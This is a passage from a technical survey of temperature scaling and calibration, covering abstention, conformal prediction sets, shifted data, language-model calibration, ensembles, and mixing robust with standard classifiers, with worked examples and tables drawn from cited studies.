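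The temperature that calibrates a classifier may not sharpen its confidence enough for abstaining. Across all 84 classifiers, choosing the temperature by log loss reduced the rescaled area by 0.037 on average. Choosing it by the area itself reduced the area by 0.058, and using the normalised logit reduced it by 0.069. These averages count increases in the area and very small reductions as zero, assuming users would keep softmax confidence whenever the alternative didn't clearly help. Only 58 of the classifiers improved noticeably, so users need some labelled examples to check whether theirs would. Fewer than 500 images were enough to tune the normalised logit on ImageNet.

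After these repairs, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how it ranked against the others at abstaining. The study can't show why particular networks were underconfident, because it used already trained networks that differ in many ways. Training the same network with and without label smoothing would directly test whether label smoothing is a cause.

A later paper, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, is less favourable to temperature scaling. It measures the gap between a classifier's accuracy at each coverage and the accuracy it would have if it ranked all its correct predictions above its incorrect ones. It compares four confidence scores for three networks on CIFAR-100, averaged over five training runs. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. A training method that relabels uncertain examples reduced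 the gap slightly, and averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most.

The paper attributes temperature's weak effect to how rarely it changes the ranking of inputs by confidence, but it tests only temperatures chosen for calibration. In the ImageNet study, choosing the temperature for abstention gave larger gains, mostly for classifiers whose initial ranking was poor. The CIFAR-100 result therefore shows that lowering ECE does not always improve abstention, but it does not rule out that temperature can improve it.

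Someone who uses a selective classifier must also choose a threshold. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when image classifiers should abstain, describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses a calibration set and a binomial confidence interval to find a threshold at which selective risk stays below a chosen limit with high probability. This guarantee holds no matter how badly calibrated the confidence scores are. But if the scores rank answers poorly, coverage falls, because the threshold must reject many correct answers to exclude enough mistakes.

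### Lists of possible labels

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of labels instead of a single label, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Give each example in a calibration set a score that is high when the classifier's output disagrees with the true label.
2. Sort the scores and take a threshold slightly above the 90% mark. With 999 examples, it is the 900th lowest score.
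3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and include those at or below the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to fall at any position among theirs, so it is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. The guarantee requires no assumption about the classifier, so it holds even for a bad one, though the sets are then large. It holds only on average over all inputs, so the sets could contain the true label for 99% of the images in one class and 60% in another.

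The score determines which labels enter the set. LAC, the simplest method, scores each label as 1 minus its probability, so it includes every label whose probability is high enough. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) scores a label by adding up the probabilities from the most likely label down to that label. In effect, APS adds labels in order of probability until their total reaches the threshold, so harder inputs get larger sets. RAPS adds a penalty for large sets.

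Researchers often calibrated the temperature before applying these methods, on the assumption that better probabilities would give better sets. Dabah and Tirer tested this with six image classifiers and 100 random splits of the data. The table shows four of the classifiers before and after fitting a temperature, in the 2024 version of their paper. The class gap is the difference in percentage points between 90% and the actual share of sets that contain the true label, averaged over the 5% of classes where it is largest:

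| Classifier | $T$ | APS set size | APS class gap | LAC set size | LAC class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 23.1 → 23.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 13.9 → 12.9 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 1.47 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 9.5 → 7.8 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 11.5 → 12.2 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 11.1 → 11.2 |

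Calibration flattened the probabilities of all six classifiers. This made the APS and RAPS prediction sets larger but more equal in how they treated the classes. The LAC sets barely changed. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the inputs got a larger set, about half kept the same size and only a few got a smaller one, so a few extreme cases can't explain the larger average set size.

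The sets grow even though flattening also lowers the APS threshold, which on its own would shrink them. By the majorisation result proved earlier, a higher temperature lowers the total probability of the top $L$ labels for every $L$. This lowers the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, as well as the totals for new inputs. The sets grow if the totals for typical inputs fall further than the threshold does.

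Hard calibration examples usually set the threshold. In a made-up case with 101 classes, suppose the classifier assigns one such example probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.14 for its top three labels and spreads the remaining 0.06 evenly over the other 98. The third label is correct, so the threshold is the sum of the top three probabilities, 0.94. A typical new input has a top label with probability 0.95, so its set contains only that label. At $T = 1.5$, the threshold falls to 0.656, if the same example still sets it. But the typical input's top label falls to 0.605 and each of its 100 other labels gets 0.004, so its set needs 14 labels to reach the threshold.

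In the ICML 2025 version of their paper, Dabah and Tirer report that as the temperature increases, the average APS set grows to a peak and then shrinks, while the class gap narrows and then widens. At extreme temperatures, every label has nearly the same probability, so a set's total probability depends almost entirely on how many labels it includes. APS then lists about the same number of labels for every input, enough to include the true label 90% of the time. The true label is among ResNet-152's top five for 94% of ImageNet images, so about five labels would be enough, compared with the average of 11.1 that APS lists at the calibrated temperature. The class gap widens again because fixed-length lists miss the true label more often in difficult classes.

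In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion about calibration. They applied six calibration methods to a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and all six lowered ECE but enlarged the APS and RAPS sets for a 90% coverage target. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 8.79% to 3.62% and raised the average APS set size from 4.91 labels to 6.69. On ImageNet, lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 shrank VGG16's sets from about 20 labels to 5.

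Sharpening can go too far, however. Xi and colleagues found that one network's APS sets grew again at temperatures of 0.2 and below, because rounding turned many small probabilities into zeros and made those labels indistinguishable. They also prove that an upper limit on the average set size falls as the temperature falls. This makes smaller sets plausible but doesn't guarantee them, since the sets can grow while staying under the limit.

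Calibration did shorten the lists in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, but that method, like LAC, applies its cutoff to each label's probability rather than to the running total.

Dabah and Tirer suggest using two temperatures, a calibrated one for the reported probabilities and another for building the prediction sets. Users who want short sets can choose a low temperature for them, while those who care more about treating every class alike can choose a higher one. The experiments show this trade-off for image classifiers that were initially overconfident. Calibrating an underconfident classifier sharpens its probabilities, so the same reasoning suggests that calibration would shorten the sets and widen the gap between classes.

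### When the data change

All the methods so far assume that new inputs resemble the calibration set. In practice, inputs can change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera gets dirty. A temperature fitted to the old data may then no longer match confidence to accuracy, because the change can lower accuracy without lowering confidence by the same amount.

Sharpening is especially prone to this problem. Suppose a two-class classifier is always 80% confident and right 90% of the time on clear images. A temperature of 0.63 raises its confidence to 90% and calibrates it perfectly. Fog reduces its accuracy to 75% but leaves the size of its logits unchanged. The sharpened classifier is now overconfident by 15 percentage points, while the original would have been overconfident by only 5. The right temperature for foggy images is 1.26, which lowers the original classifier's confidence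 instead of raising it, and finding that temperature requires labeled foggy images.

Temperature scaling can't correct for some other changes in the data. For example, it can't shift the probabilities towards a class that has become much more common.

A large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues is the standard early warning about changed data. Cattelan and Silva summarise this line of work as showing that changed data can harm calibration, especially after a correction such as temperature scaling, so they checked whether their own fixes for abstention would still work on such data. They tuned each method on clean ImageNet images, then tested it on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, and on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.

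The better rankings largely survived. The table shows how much of the changed data a ResNet-50 could answer while keeping its original accuracy of 80.8%:

| | ImageNet-C, severity 2 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everything | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| Coverage with softmax confidence | 52.3% | 76.2% |
| Coverage with $T$ chosen for abstention | 55.9% | 76.2% |
| Coverage with the normalised top logit | 58.6% | 78.7% |

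Confidence can still rank inputs usefully when changed data makes its probabilities wrong. If fog lowers every input's chance of being classified correctly by a similar amount, confidence becomes too high, but the order remains useful. However, reaching these coverages requires the right threshold for the changed data, and choosing it takes labeled examples of that data. A threshold chosen on clean images would usually accept too many mistakes. The results show that a better ranking is available, but they don't show that a system in use would automatically keep its accuracy.

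More recent experiments confirm that abstention works less well when the data change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tests networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on cancer images from a hospital that supplied no training data. As the change became more severe, accuracy at each coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking of the predictions would allow, so the classifiers became worse at abstaining on their own mistakes. The tests measure the whole selective classifier and don't compare results with and without a fitted temperature, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from calibrating on data that differ from the test data.

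*Know When to Abstain* (2025) replaces softmax confidence with scores based on likelihood ratios. It reports that these scores gave the best risk-coverage trade-off of the methods compared on two large image models, CLIP and EVA. To check whether the size of those models' training data explained the gains, it repeats the tests on changed data with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and attributes the gains to the scores themselves. This supports changing the confidence score, which a single temperature can do only to a limited extent.

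Changed data also affect conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and the new ones come from the same source. Once the data change, sets built to contain the true label 90% of the time can contain it much less often, and no choice of temperature restores the guarantee. Roitman's 2026 guide still lists calibration on changed data among the open challenges for fast decision models.

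### Language models after further training

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. It predicts a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its calibration can mean how closely the probabilities of single tokens match how often those tokens come next (next-token calibration), or how closely its confidence in an answer matches how often the answer is right, however it is worded (semantic calibration).

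Language models learn first from large amounts of text and then from further training, called post-training, which makes them more useful. According to Mattei and Loureiro, a 2025 study by Nakkiran and colleagues found that language models are fairly well calibrated in both senses after the first stage. Post-training with reinforcement learning can worsen this calibration, and so can letting the model reason in writing before it answers.

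The difference in training goals may explain this. The first stage minimises log loss on the next token, which rewards accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, so a model can often earn more reward by putting more probability on its best answer than the evidence justifies. Written reasoning adds a separate problem, because once the model has reasoned its way to a conclusion, the final token may be almost certain even if the reasoning is wrong. The probability of that token then doesn't reflect the chance of an earlier error.

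If post-training makes a model overconfident by a similar factor on all inputs, a temperature above 1 can correct it. Mattei and Loureiro name two methods from 2024 that extend this idea. In Thermometer, by Shen and colleagues, a second model learns from several tasks and predicts a temperature for a new one. Adaptive temperature scaling, by Xie and colleagues, predicts a separate temperature for each token. Both methods still need labelled examples. Testing on similar questions can show that the correction works for those questions, but not that it works for the very different ones a general-purpose model will also receive.

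Changing the temperature may also change which answer is most likely, even though it keeps the tokens' ranking by probability. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, a model might give a probability of 0.4 to the reply "Sydney" and 0.2 to each of three differently worded replies that all mean Canberra, so Canberra leads by 0.6 to 0.4. Applying $T = 0.5$ to the four complete replies squares their probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives Sydney 0.57 and the three Canberra replies 0.43 together. "Sydney" is the most likely single reply at both temperatures, but the most likely meaning changes from Canberra, which is right, to Sydney, which is wrong. Calibrating tokens or exact replies therefore doesn't guarantee calibrated answers.

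Some systems instead prompt the model for its confidence. Roitman describes confidence stated in words as notoriously poorly calibrated. A user can still apply a temperature to it, even though it isn't a softmax output, by converting it to odds. A stated confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and $T = 2$ takes the square root, giving 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. Temperature doesn't change how the stated numbers rank the answers, so if a model gives 90% for almost everything, no temperature can separate its good answers from its bad ones.

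### Two tokens that defy the thermostat

Users of language models mostly know temperature as a setting they choose by hand. At each step, the software divides the logits by the temperature $T$ and draws the next token at random from the resulting probabilities. Raising $T$ always increases the entropy of a single token's distribution, but Mattei and Loureiro show with a toy model that it does not always make a whole sequence more varied.

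Their model writes two tokens, each of which is 0 or 1. The first is 1 with a probability of 0.51. After a 1, the second token is also 1 with a probability of 0.51, so it is almost a coin toss. After a 0, the second token is 1 with a probability of only 0.01, so it is almost certain to be another 0. Applying the temperature to each step separately gives these results:

| $T$ | Chance that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the second token after 0 | Entropy of the second token after 1 | Entropy of the whole sequence |
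|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.000 | 0.674 | 1.077 |
| 0.57 | 0.518 | 0.003 | 0.693 | 1.052 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.056 | 0.693 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.306 | 0.693 | 1.194 |

Between $T = 0.1$ and $T = 0.57$, the entropy of every single step rises, yet the entropy of the whole sequence falls. The entropy of a sequence is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second:

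$$H(x_1, x_2) = H(x_1) + P(x_1 = 0)\,H(x_2 \mid 0) + P(x_1 = 1)\,H(x_2 \mid 1).$$

A low temperature favours a first token of 1, after which the second token is a coin toss. Raising the temperature makes a first token of 0 more common, after which the second token is nearly certain. This adds 0.019 to the uncertainty about the first token but cuts the average uncertainty about the second by 0.043, so the total falls. At higher temperatures the second token becomes uncertain after a 0 as well, and the total rises again.

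Tempering the whole sequence would avoid this. It treats each complete sequence as a class, raises its probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. The theorem for single predictions then applies, so entropy always rises with the temperature. But rescaling requires a sum over every possible sequence. The toy model has four sequences, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion of length two. Mattei and Loureiro describe a 2023 approximation by Shih and colleagues, who found in experiments that it balanced quality and variety better than tempering each step.

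The two procedures can make different texts the most likely. At $T = 1$, the most likely sequence in the toy model is 00, with a probability of 0.49, followed by 11 with 0.26. Tempering whole sequences keeps 00 the most likely at every temperature. Tempering each step preserves the order of the tokens at that step, but below a temperature of about 0.08 the sequence 11 becomes more likely than 00, because the first step puts more and more of its probability on 1 as the temperature falls. A map that preserves every label can therefore still change the most likely outcome once several predictions are combined.

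The example proves that raising the temperature can make sequences less varied, but not that this happens in ordinary use. Entropy falls by only about 2%, and the probabilities are chosen to produce that fall. Mattei and Loureiro leave the example's relevance to real language models for future research. They cite 2024 experiments by Peeperkorn and colleagues, which found only a very weak correlation between temperature and the creativity of a model's text. That result agrees with Mattei and Loureiro's doubts about temperature, but it doesn't test whether the entropy of real text ever falls as the temperature rises, because the experiments measured creativity rather than entropy.

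## Averaging several models: when a change of confidence changes the label

An ensemble classifies an input by combining the predictions of several models, usually by averaging their probabilities. As an earlier example showed, sharpening one model can change the ensemble's label without changing the label that any individual model predicts.

### Sharpening one model

Suppose one model gives two classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and another gives them (0.3, 0.7). The average is (0.45, 0.55), so the ensemble predicts class 2. Setting $T = 1/3$ for the first model cubes its probabilities and rescales them, giving (0.77, 0.23). That model still predicts class 1, but the average is now (0.54, 0.46), so the ensemble switches to class 1.

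When two models disagree about two classes, the average always follows the more confident one. The ensemble's label therefore changes once the first model's confidence passes the second's 0.7, which happens at any temperature below about 0.48. The change helps only if the first model is right more often than the second on the inputs whose labels switch, and the probabilities alone can't show this.

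### Giving every model the same temperature

A shared temperature can't change the label in that example, because with two classes it never changes which model is more confident. It can with three models. Suppose two models give (0.6, 0.4) and a third gives (0.1, 0.9):

| Shared temperature | Class 1, first two models | Class 1, third model | Class 1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 2$ | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
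| $T = 1$ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| $T = 1/3$ | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| $T$ near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

At $T = 1$, the third model's strong preference outweighs the other two models' weak preferences for class 1, and the ensemble predicts class 2. Below a temperature of about 0.37, it predicts class 1. As $T$ approaches zero, each model gives nearly all its probability to its top class, so averaging the probabilities becomes majority voting (with more than two classes, the class with the most votes wins, even without a majority).

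With three classes, a change in temperature can change the label even when only two models are averaged. If one model has the logits (2, −9, 1) and the other has (0, 1.6, 0), their average probabilities favour class 1 at $T = 1$, by 0.44 to 0.36, but favour class 2 at $T = 0.5$, by 0.462 to 0.459.

### Averaging logits instead

Some ensembles average the logits and apply softmax afterwards. The result is the normalised geometric mean of the models' probabilities. For each class, it multiplies the $M$ models' probabilities together and takes the $M$th root, then rescales:

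$$\text{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m z_m\Bigr)_k \propto \Bigl(\prod_m p_{m,k}\Bigr)^{1/M}.$$

A shared temperature can't change the label predicted by an ensemble that averages logits. Dividing every model's logits by $T$ is the same as dividing their average by $T$, so the classes keep their order. For the three models above, this ensemble gives class 1 a probability of 0.39 at $T = 1$ and predicts class 2 at every temperature.

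At high temperature, averaging probabilities and averaging logits give the same label. Each model's probabilities are then close to $1/K$ and differ from it almost in proportion to the logits, so the class with the highest average probability is also the one with the highest average logit. As the models' shared temperature is lowered, the label from averaging probabilities therefore changes from the one that averaging logits would give to the one that a vote would give.

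This guarantee holds only when all the models share one temperature. Sharpening only one model gives its logits more weight, and in the two-model example this changes the label under logit averaging too. Applying the same nonlinear map to every model's logits can also change the label. If two models have the logits (1, 0) and a third has (0, 1.5), the average is (0.67, 0.5), which favours class 1. Cubing every logit before averaging gives (0.67, 1.13), which favours class 2.

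If all the models predict the same label, both kinds of average keep it at any temperature. Despite its name, ensemble temperature scaling, the 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, mixes versions of one model's output, not the outputs of separately trained models, so it never changes a label.

### Why an average of calibrated models is underconfident

Wu and Gales (2021) argue in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average. Its confidence is the average probability they give to its label, and no member gives that label more probability than its own top label. So if the members' confidence matches their accuracy, and averaging makes the ensemble more accurate than they are, the ensemble's accuracy must exceed its confidence.

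If averaging raises accuracy by 5 percentage points over the typical member, and the members' overall confidence matches their accuracy, the ensemble is underconfident by at least 5 points, so its ECE is at least 5%.

For example, take three models that are always 80% confident about one of two equally common classes, are right 80% of the time, and make their errors independently:

| Votes | Share of inputs | Confidence of the average | Actual accuracy |
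|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Overall, the ensemble is right 89.6% of the time, but its mean confidence is 70.4%. Three independent models that agree are much stronger evidence than one, but averaging their outputs gives no more confidence than a single model. Sharpening the average with $T = 0.3$ raises the confidence to 0.99 when all three agree and 0.79 when two agree, which almost exactly matches the ensemble's accuracy in each case. Real networks tend to make many of the same mistakes, so they need less sharpening.

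Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, tie the loss of confidence to disagreement. For two classes, let $p$ be the predicted probability of class 1, and let $Y$ be 1 if class 1 is correct and 0 otherwise. They define the score

$$D(p) = E\bigl[(Y - p)^2\bigr] - E\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr],$$

which is zero for a calibrated model and negative for one that is less confident than its squared error warrants. For the average $\bar p$ of $M$ models, it satisfies

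$$D(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(p_m) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} E\bigl[(p_i - p_j)^2\bigr].$$

The last term is the models' average squared disagreement. In the example above, each model scores 0 and their average scores −0.077. The average of perfectly calibrated models is itself miscalibrated unless the models are identical.

Averaging can still improve calibration when the members are overconfident, because the underconfidence it introduces partly cancels their overconfidence. This may be why ensembles have a reputation for good calibration. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles that forecast El Niño, describes the same pattern. Averaging made predictions more accurate without a matching rise in confidence, which worsened ECE unless the members had been overconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging corrected this.

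### Before or after averaging

There are three common ways to add temperature to an ensemble that averages probabilities:

| Procedure | What the temperature is chosen to suit | Can it change the ensemble's label? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate temperatures, then average | Each model on its own | Yes |
| One shared temperature, then average | The ensemble | Yes |
| Average, then one temperature | The ensemble | No |

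Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that ensembles need a temperature, and that comparing them by log loss without one can rank them wrongly. In their clearest example, each network in an ImageNet ensemble sees a differently cropped or flipped copy of the image. This raised accuracy but worsened log loss, so the method looked harmful. After temperature scaling, the ensemble had a better log loss with altered images than without them. The extreme crops had worsened its calibration, and milder ones avoided the problem.

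Rahaman and Thiery then compared the procedures. They worked mainly with small training sets and ensembles of 30 networks, trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. With 5,000 training images from CIFAR-100, a single network had an ECE of 5.4%. Averaging raised accuracy from 46.8% to 55.3% but also raised ECE to 17.8%. Fitting a temperature after averaging cut ECE to 2.1%. In all their experiments, the best temperature for the ensemble was below 1.

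They also trained on the full CIFAR-100 training set without mixup, which left the networks overconfident:

| CIFAR-100, full training set | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the original networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Average of the separately calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
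| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating each network before averaging more than doubled the ensemble's ECE. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 points, so with nearly calibrated members, the ensemble's ECE had to be at least roughly that large.

Wu and Gales found a much smaller difference. They also used CIFAR-100, with four network designs, but chose temperatures to minimise ECE instead of log loss:

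| Network | No temperature | Separate temperatures, then average | Average, then one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11.55% | 3.24% | 2.19% |
| DenseNet-100 | 2.54% | 2.08% | 1.83% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.58% | 1.62% | 1.56% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 3.22% | 1.88% | 1.82% |

Applying the temperature after averaging gives the lowest ECE in every row, but for three of the four designs the advantage over separate temperatures is well within the variation between runs. Choosing temperatures by ECE worsened DenseNet-100's log loss from 0.670 to 0.685, even with the temperature applied after averaging.

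These results seem to conflict with the 13.2% that Rahaman and Thiery report for separately calibrated networks, probably because the two papers chose their separate temperatures differently. Rahaman and Thiery fitted each temperature to its own network. Wu and Gales probably chose theirs to minimise the ensemble's ECE rather than each network's. They write only that the temperatures minimised ECE on held-out images, but elsewhere in the paper they show that individually calibrated networks form an underconfident ensemble.

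If so, the order of the steps matters less than which loss the temperature is fitted to. Rahaman and Thiery's results support this. A shared temperature applied before averaging did about as well as one applied afterwards when they fitted it to the ensemble's loss. The fitted temperature left each network slightly overconfident, and averaging then lowered the confidence to about the right level.

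### A newer test on four kinds of data

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, repeated the comparison on images, molecules, tabular data and news articles, with ensembles of four or eight networks. They chose temperatures by log loss and averaged the results over five or ten runs. The table shows ECE when they held back 5% of the training data for calibration, and how much averaging improved accuracy over a single network:

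| Dataset | Accuracy gain from averaging | No temperature | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.7 points | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.6 points | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Covertype (tabular) | 0.1 points | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| AG News (text) | 2.1 points | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Separate temperatures never beat a shared one, and on three datasets they were worse than no temperature scaling. The harm was much smaller than in Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment, as the theory predicts, because averaging improved accuracy much less here.

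The shared temperature clearly helped only on CIFAR-10, and it made ECE worse on the molecules. The molecule result is weak evidence against it, because with only 822 test molecules, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of roughly 2% to 3% by chance. ECE and log loss also sometimes moved in opposite directions. With 20% of the data held back, the shared temperature raised ECE on the molecules from 3.9% to 4.8% but lowered log loss from 0.449 to 0.443.

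Fredsgaard and Schmidt also compared applying a shared temperature to the models before averaging with applying a single temperature after averaging. The two methods had nearly identical log loss, ECE and best temperatures, though the comparison used only one run per dataset. This agrees with Rahaman and Thiery.

Label changes were rare, or at least their effects on the error rate cancelled out. With 5% of the data held back, no procedure changed an ensemble's error rate by more than 0.04 percentage points. In Wu and Gales's experiments, the largest change was also 0.04 points. Networks of the same design agree on most inputs, and fitted temperatures are seldom extreme, so few averages are close enough for the label to change. Labels could change more often when the models differ more, as a robust classifier and a standard one do.

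Very small calibration sets caused larger problems. In one setting with about 50 calibration images per network, the average error rate of single CIFAR-10 networks rose from 4.8% to 14.3% after scaling. A positive temperature can't cause this rise because it never changes a single network's labels. A negative temperature reverses the ranking of the classes and makes almost every prediction wrong. One such failure in ten runs would produce both the reported average and its standard error of 9.5 points, so the fitting software probably allowed negative values. Limiting the search to positive temperatures would have prevented the failure.

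The same lesson applies to choosing when to stop training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared stopping each network when its own held-out loss stopped improving with stopping it when the ensemble's did. Using the ensemble's loss led to longer training, which generally left the individual networks with worse calibration and higher log loss, but the ensembles had lower error and log loss. Adding a temperature afterwards brought no significant further benefit.

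### Doubt and disagreement

When a temperature is applied after averaging, the result depends only on the average, not on whether the models are each unsure or disagree with each other. Two models that both give class 1 a probability of 0.7 have the same average as two that give it 0.95 and 0.45. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of uncertainty to several doctors who are all unsure of a diagnosis and several who confidently contradict each other. Disagreement often grows on inputs unlike the training data, where lower confidence may be appropriate even if the ensemble is underconfident elsewhere.

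Their method adds a second adjustable number, $c$, which controls how far the models' logits lie from their average $\bar z$:

$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar z + c\,(z_m - \bar z)}{T}\right).$$

At $c = 1$ the formula applies a shared temperature to every model and then averages their probabilities. At $c = 0$ the models' adjusted logits become identical, which is equivalent to averaging the logits. Values of $c$ above 1 exaggerate disagreement between models. With $T = 1$ and $c = 2$, the two models that agree on 0.7 still give 0.7, but the pair at 0.95 and 0.45 now gives 0.57. Heiss and colleagues choose $T$ and $c$ together by minimising the ensemble's log loss on held-out data. Because the adjustment comes before averaging, it can change the predicted label.

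Heiss and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of fine-tuned language models that classify text. Compared with earlier calibration methods, it reduced log loss by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20%. In some cases, five models calibrated this way outperformed temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50, while needing about a tenth of the computation to run. These are the best results, not typical ones, and the researchers describe the paper as a preliminary version with more tests under way.

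## Sharpening a robust classifier so that it can be mixed with an accurate one

A standard and a robust classifier disagree far more often than the similar networks in most ensembles. On CIFAR-100, the standard network in *MixedNUTS* correctly labels 91.38% of ordinary (clean) test images but none under attack. The robust network correctly labels 75.22% of clean images and 42.67% under attack. A mixed classifier averages the two networks' probabilities to try to keep most of the standard network's clean accuracy and most of the robust network's accuracy under attack. Its success depends on how confident each network is when it's right and when it's wrong.

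### Mixing probabilities instead of logits

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine two finished networks without retraining either:

$$p_k = (1-\alpha)\,p_k^{\text{std}} + \alpha\,p_k^{\text{rob}}.$$

The mixed classifier averages the two classifiers' probabilities, with weight $\alpha$ on the robust classifier and $1-\alpha$ on the standard one. No probability exceeds 1, so the standard classifier can add at most $1-\alpha$ to a wrong label. Logits have no such limit, so if they were averaged instead, an attacker who drove one of the standard classifier's logits high enough could override the robust classifier. When tested, averaging logits gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

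They tested the mixture on CIFAR-10 with two ResNet-18 networks and an attack that used the whole mixture's gradients. As $\alpha$ passed 0.5, accuracy under attack jumped from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the robust network achieved alone. Clean accuracy fell much more slowly as $\alpha$ rose further, so a mixture could gain a lot of robustness with only a small loss of clean accuracy.

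### When robust classifiers are confident

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, trace this favourable trade-off to the robust network's confidence. The table shows the average confidence margins of the two ResNet-18 networks. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

| Network | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Attacked, right | Attacked, wrong |
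|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.982 | 0.698 | None right | 0.986 |
| Robust | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust network's margin is much larger when it is right under attack (0.774) than when it is wrong on clean images (0.434). The medians are even further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. On clean images, the standard network is usually right and very confident, so mixing the two can correct many of the robust network's low-margin mistakes. Under attack, the standard network is confidently wrong, but the robust network's correct predictions often have a large enough margin to determine the mixture's prediction.

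Part of this pattern is probably a selection effect, because the images that the robust network still classifies correctly under attack tend to be easy.

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks with standard networks of the same designs and found that the robust ones were generally less confident. Under PGD, a common attack that resembles the ones used in robust training, the standard networks were more confident when wrong than when right.

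The pattern has exceptions. A few designs, including one that combines three networks, had similarly low confidence in their correct predictions and their mistakes. An accurate classifier mixed with such a network would override it too easily. Under an attack unlike those used in training, the robust networks' confidence was also about as poor an indicator of mistakes as the standard networks'.

### The margin that secures a label

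Suppose the robust classifier gives its label at least $m$ more probability than any other class. The worst the standard classifier can do is give a rival class a probability of 1 and the robust classifier's label a probability of 0. In the mixture, the label then leads that rival by at least

$$\alpha m - (1-\alpha).$$

This is not negative if

$$m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

A robust classifier with at least this margin therefore determines the mixture's label, apart from exact ties. The required margin is 0.67 at $\alpha = 0.6$, 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.9$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite logits. No weaker condition would be enough without some knowledge of how the standard classifier behaves under attack.

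Sharpening can raise a prediction's margin above this threshold. If the robust classifier gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its margin of 0.2 is too small at $\alpha = 0.8$. A temperature of 0.5 raises the margin to 0.42, which is enough. But the same temperature raises the margins of the robust classifier's mistakes on clean images, so the standard classifier can correct fewer of them. A useful transformation has to raise the margins of correct predictions more than those of mistakes.

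### What the rule certifies

If the robust classifier can be proven to keep the required margin under every alteration up to a given size, the mixture is guaranteed to keep its label under all of those alterations, whatever the standard classifier outputs.

One way to prove this uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast each class's probability can change as the input changes. Let $y$ be the robust classifier's label and $L_k$ the constant for class $k$. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi prove that the mixture keeps the label $y$ within a distance of

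$$r = \min_{i \ne y} \frac{(p_y - p_i) - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{L_y + L_i},$$

where the probabilities are the robust classifier's. For example, if its margin is 0.7 and the two constants always sum to 4, its own certified distance is 0.7/4 = 0.175. Mixing with $\alpha = 0.8$ cuts that to (0.7 − 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.11.

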